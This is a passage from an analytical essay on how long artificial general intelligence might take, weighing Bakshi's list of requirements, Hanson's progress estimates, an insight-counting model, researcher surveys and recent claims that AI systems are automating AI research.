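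Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that the gaps are too varied for any single advance to fill. Bakshi, a lawyer, lists 23 requirements drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Without it, a system could not serve as a witness, because its words would not refer to anything in the shared world. Bakshi holds that the requirements belong to different sciences and that none can be reduced to the others, so neither scaling alone nor one new architecture could meet them all.

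The requirements do not reduce to one another and may need separate explanations, but it does not follow that they need separate inventions. Grammar, geography and programming do not reduce to one another either, yet networks learned a good deal of all three by a single method, predicting text. Bakshi also acknowledges that human intelligence is the only example available, which makes it hard to distinguish what any general intelligence would need from what people happen to have.

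A defender of premise 3 can reply that a successful combination is itself a new concept. The argument works only if "concept" has the same meaning throughout, so this reply supports premise 3 but weakens premise 4, because well-funded teams find good combinations fairly often. If only ideas as deep as backpropagation count as concepts, a long wait is more plausible, but it is much less clear that AGI needs a new idea of that depth.

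### Measuring how far there is to go

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, suspects that human-level AI will take hundreds of years. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he compares AI to the detection of gravitational waves, which he suspects was much easier. Einstein predicted the waves in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched the successful method in 1967, and physicists detected them in 2015. But in this example the concept came first and the instruments took most of the century, so it illustrates slow engineering better than a missing idea.

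For some years, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years towards human-level ability. A typical answer was 5% to 10%. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson published this reasoning in 2012, just as neural networks were taking off.

He asked only a small number of people, and nobody knows what 10% of the way to human-level vision means. The calculation also assumes steady progress. His question was better than most surveys in one way, because it asked researchers about past progress in a subject they knew well instead of the future of the whole field.

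Another approach counts insights. The Median Group, a small research organisation, published a model of this kind in 2018. A simple version shows how it works. Suppose researchers have found n important insights, and AGI has not arrived. If nothing is known about the total required except that it is larger than n, a common assumption gives

probability that AGI needs more than m insights = n/m, for any m above n.

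With 75 insights in 75 years, there is an even chance that at most 75 more are needed, and a 10% chance that about 8 more will be enough. At the same pace, 75 more would take another 75 years. The range is so wide because the number of past insights provides almost no information about how many remain.

The count is also arbitrary. The two major breakthroughs Constantin counts are 29 years apart if backpropagation dates from 1986, 17 if it dates from Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis, which she added in a correction, and 13 if it dates from Linnainmaa's 1970 work. It also usually takes years to tell which insights mattered. Her latest example of a minor advance was the neural Turing machine, a network with an external memory, which has had little direct influence on today's leading systems. She did not list attention, which was already in use and soon became the basis of the transformer.

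Surveys that ask directly for a date can produce inconsistent answers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe similar abilities. Forecasts from several methods have moved earlier, which is some evidence against a long wait, but none of these forecasters has a record of predicting AGI correctly.

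### Who will look for the concept

Premise 4 is about how long people will take, but AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind this figure, which would be inflated if they overrate the work of similar models. No outside group has repeated the measurement.

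In the same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to the technology site Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to intervene. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

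Both companies have reasons to present their systems as capable. An independent study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), was less encouraging. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. The study covers only two papers, and developers have since released stronger models. But it tests whether a system can turn an open question into a finding that an expert accepts, and premise 4 depends on that.

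Faster engineering shortens the search for a concept only up to a point. Suppose that finding one would take people 20 years, with 12 spent writing code and running experiments and 8 spent deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the total falls to 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 years. Even if they took no time at all, the other 8 years would remain. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster and the thinking twice as fast, the total falls to 5.2 years. Some experiments cannot speed up this much, because training a large network takes weeks however quickly someone writes the code.

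Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about a long wait if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. If a concept is missing, the kind of work automated matters as much as the share. A company could automate 90% of its research by having AI write the code and run the experiments, and still need people to think of the idea worth testing.
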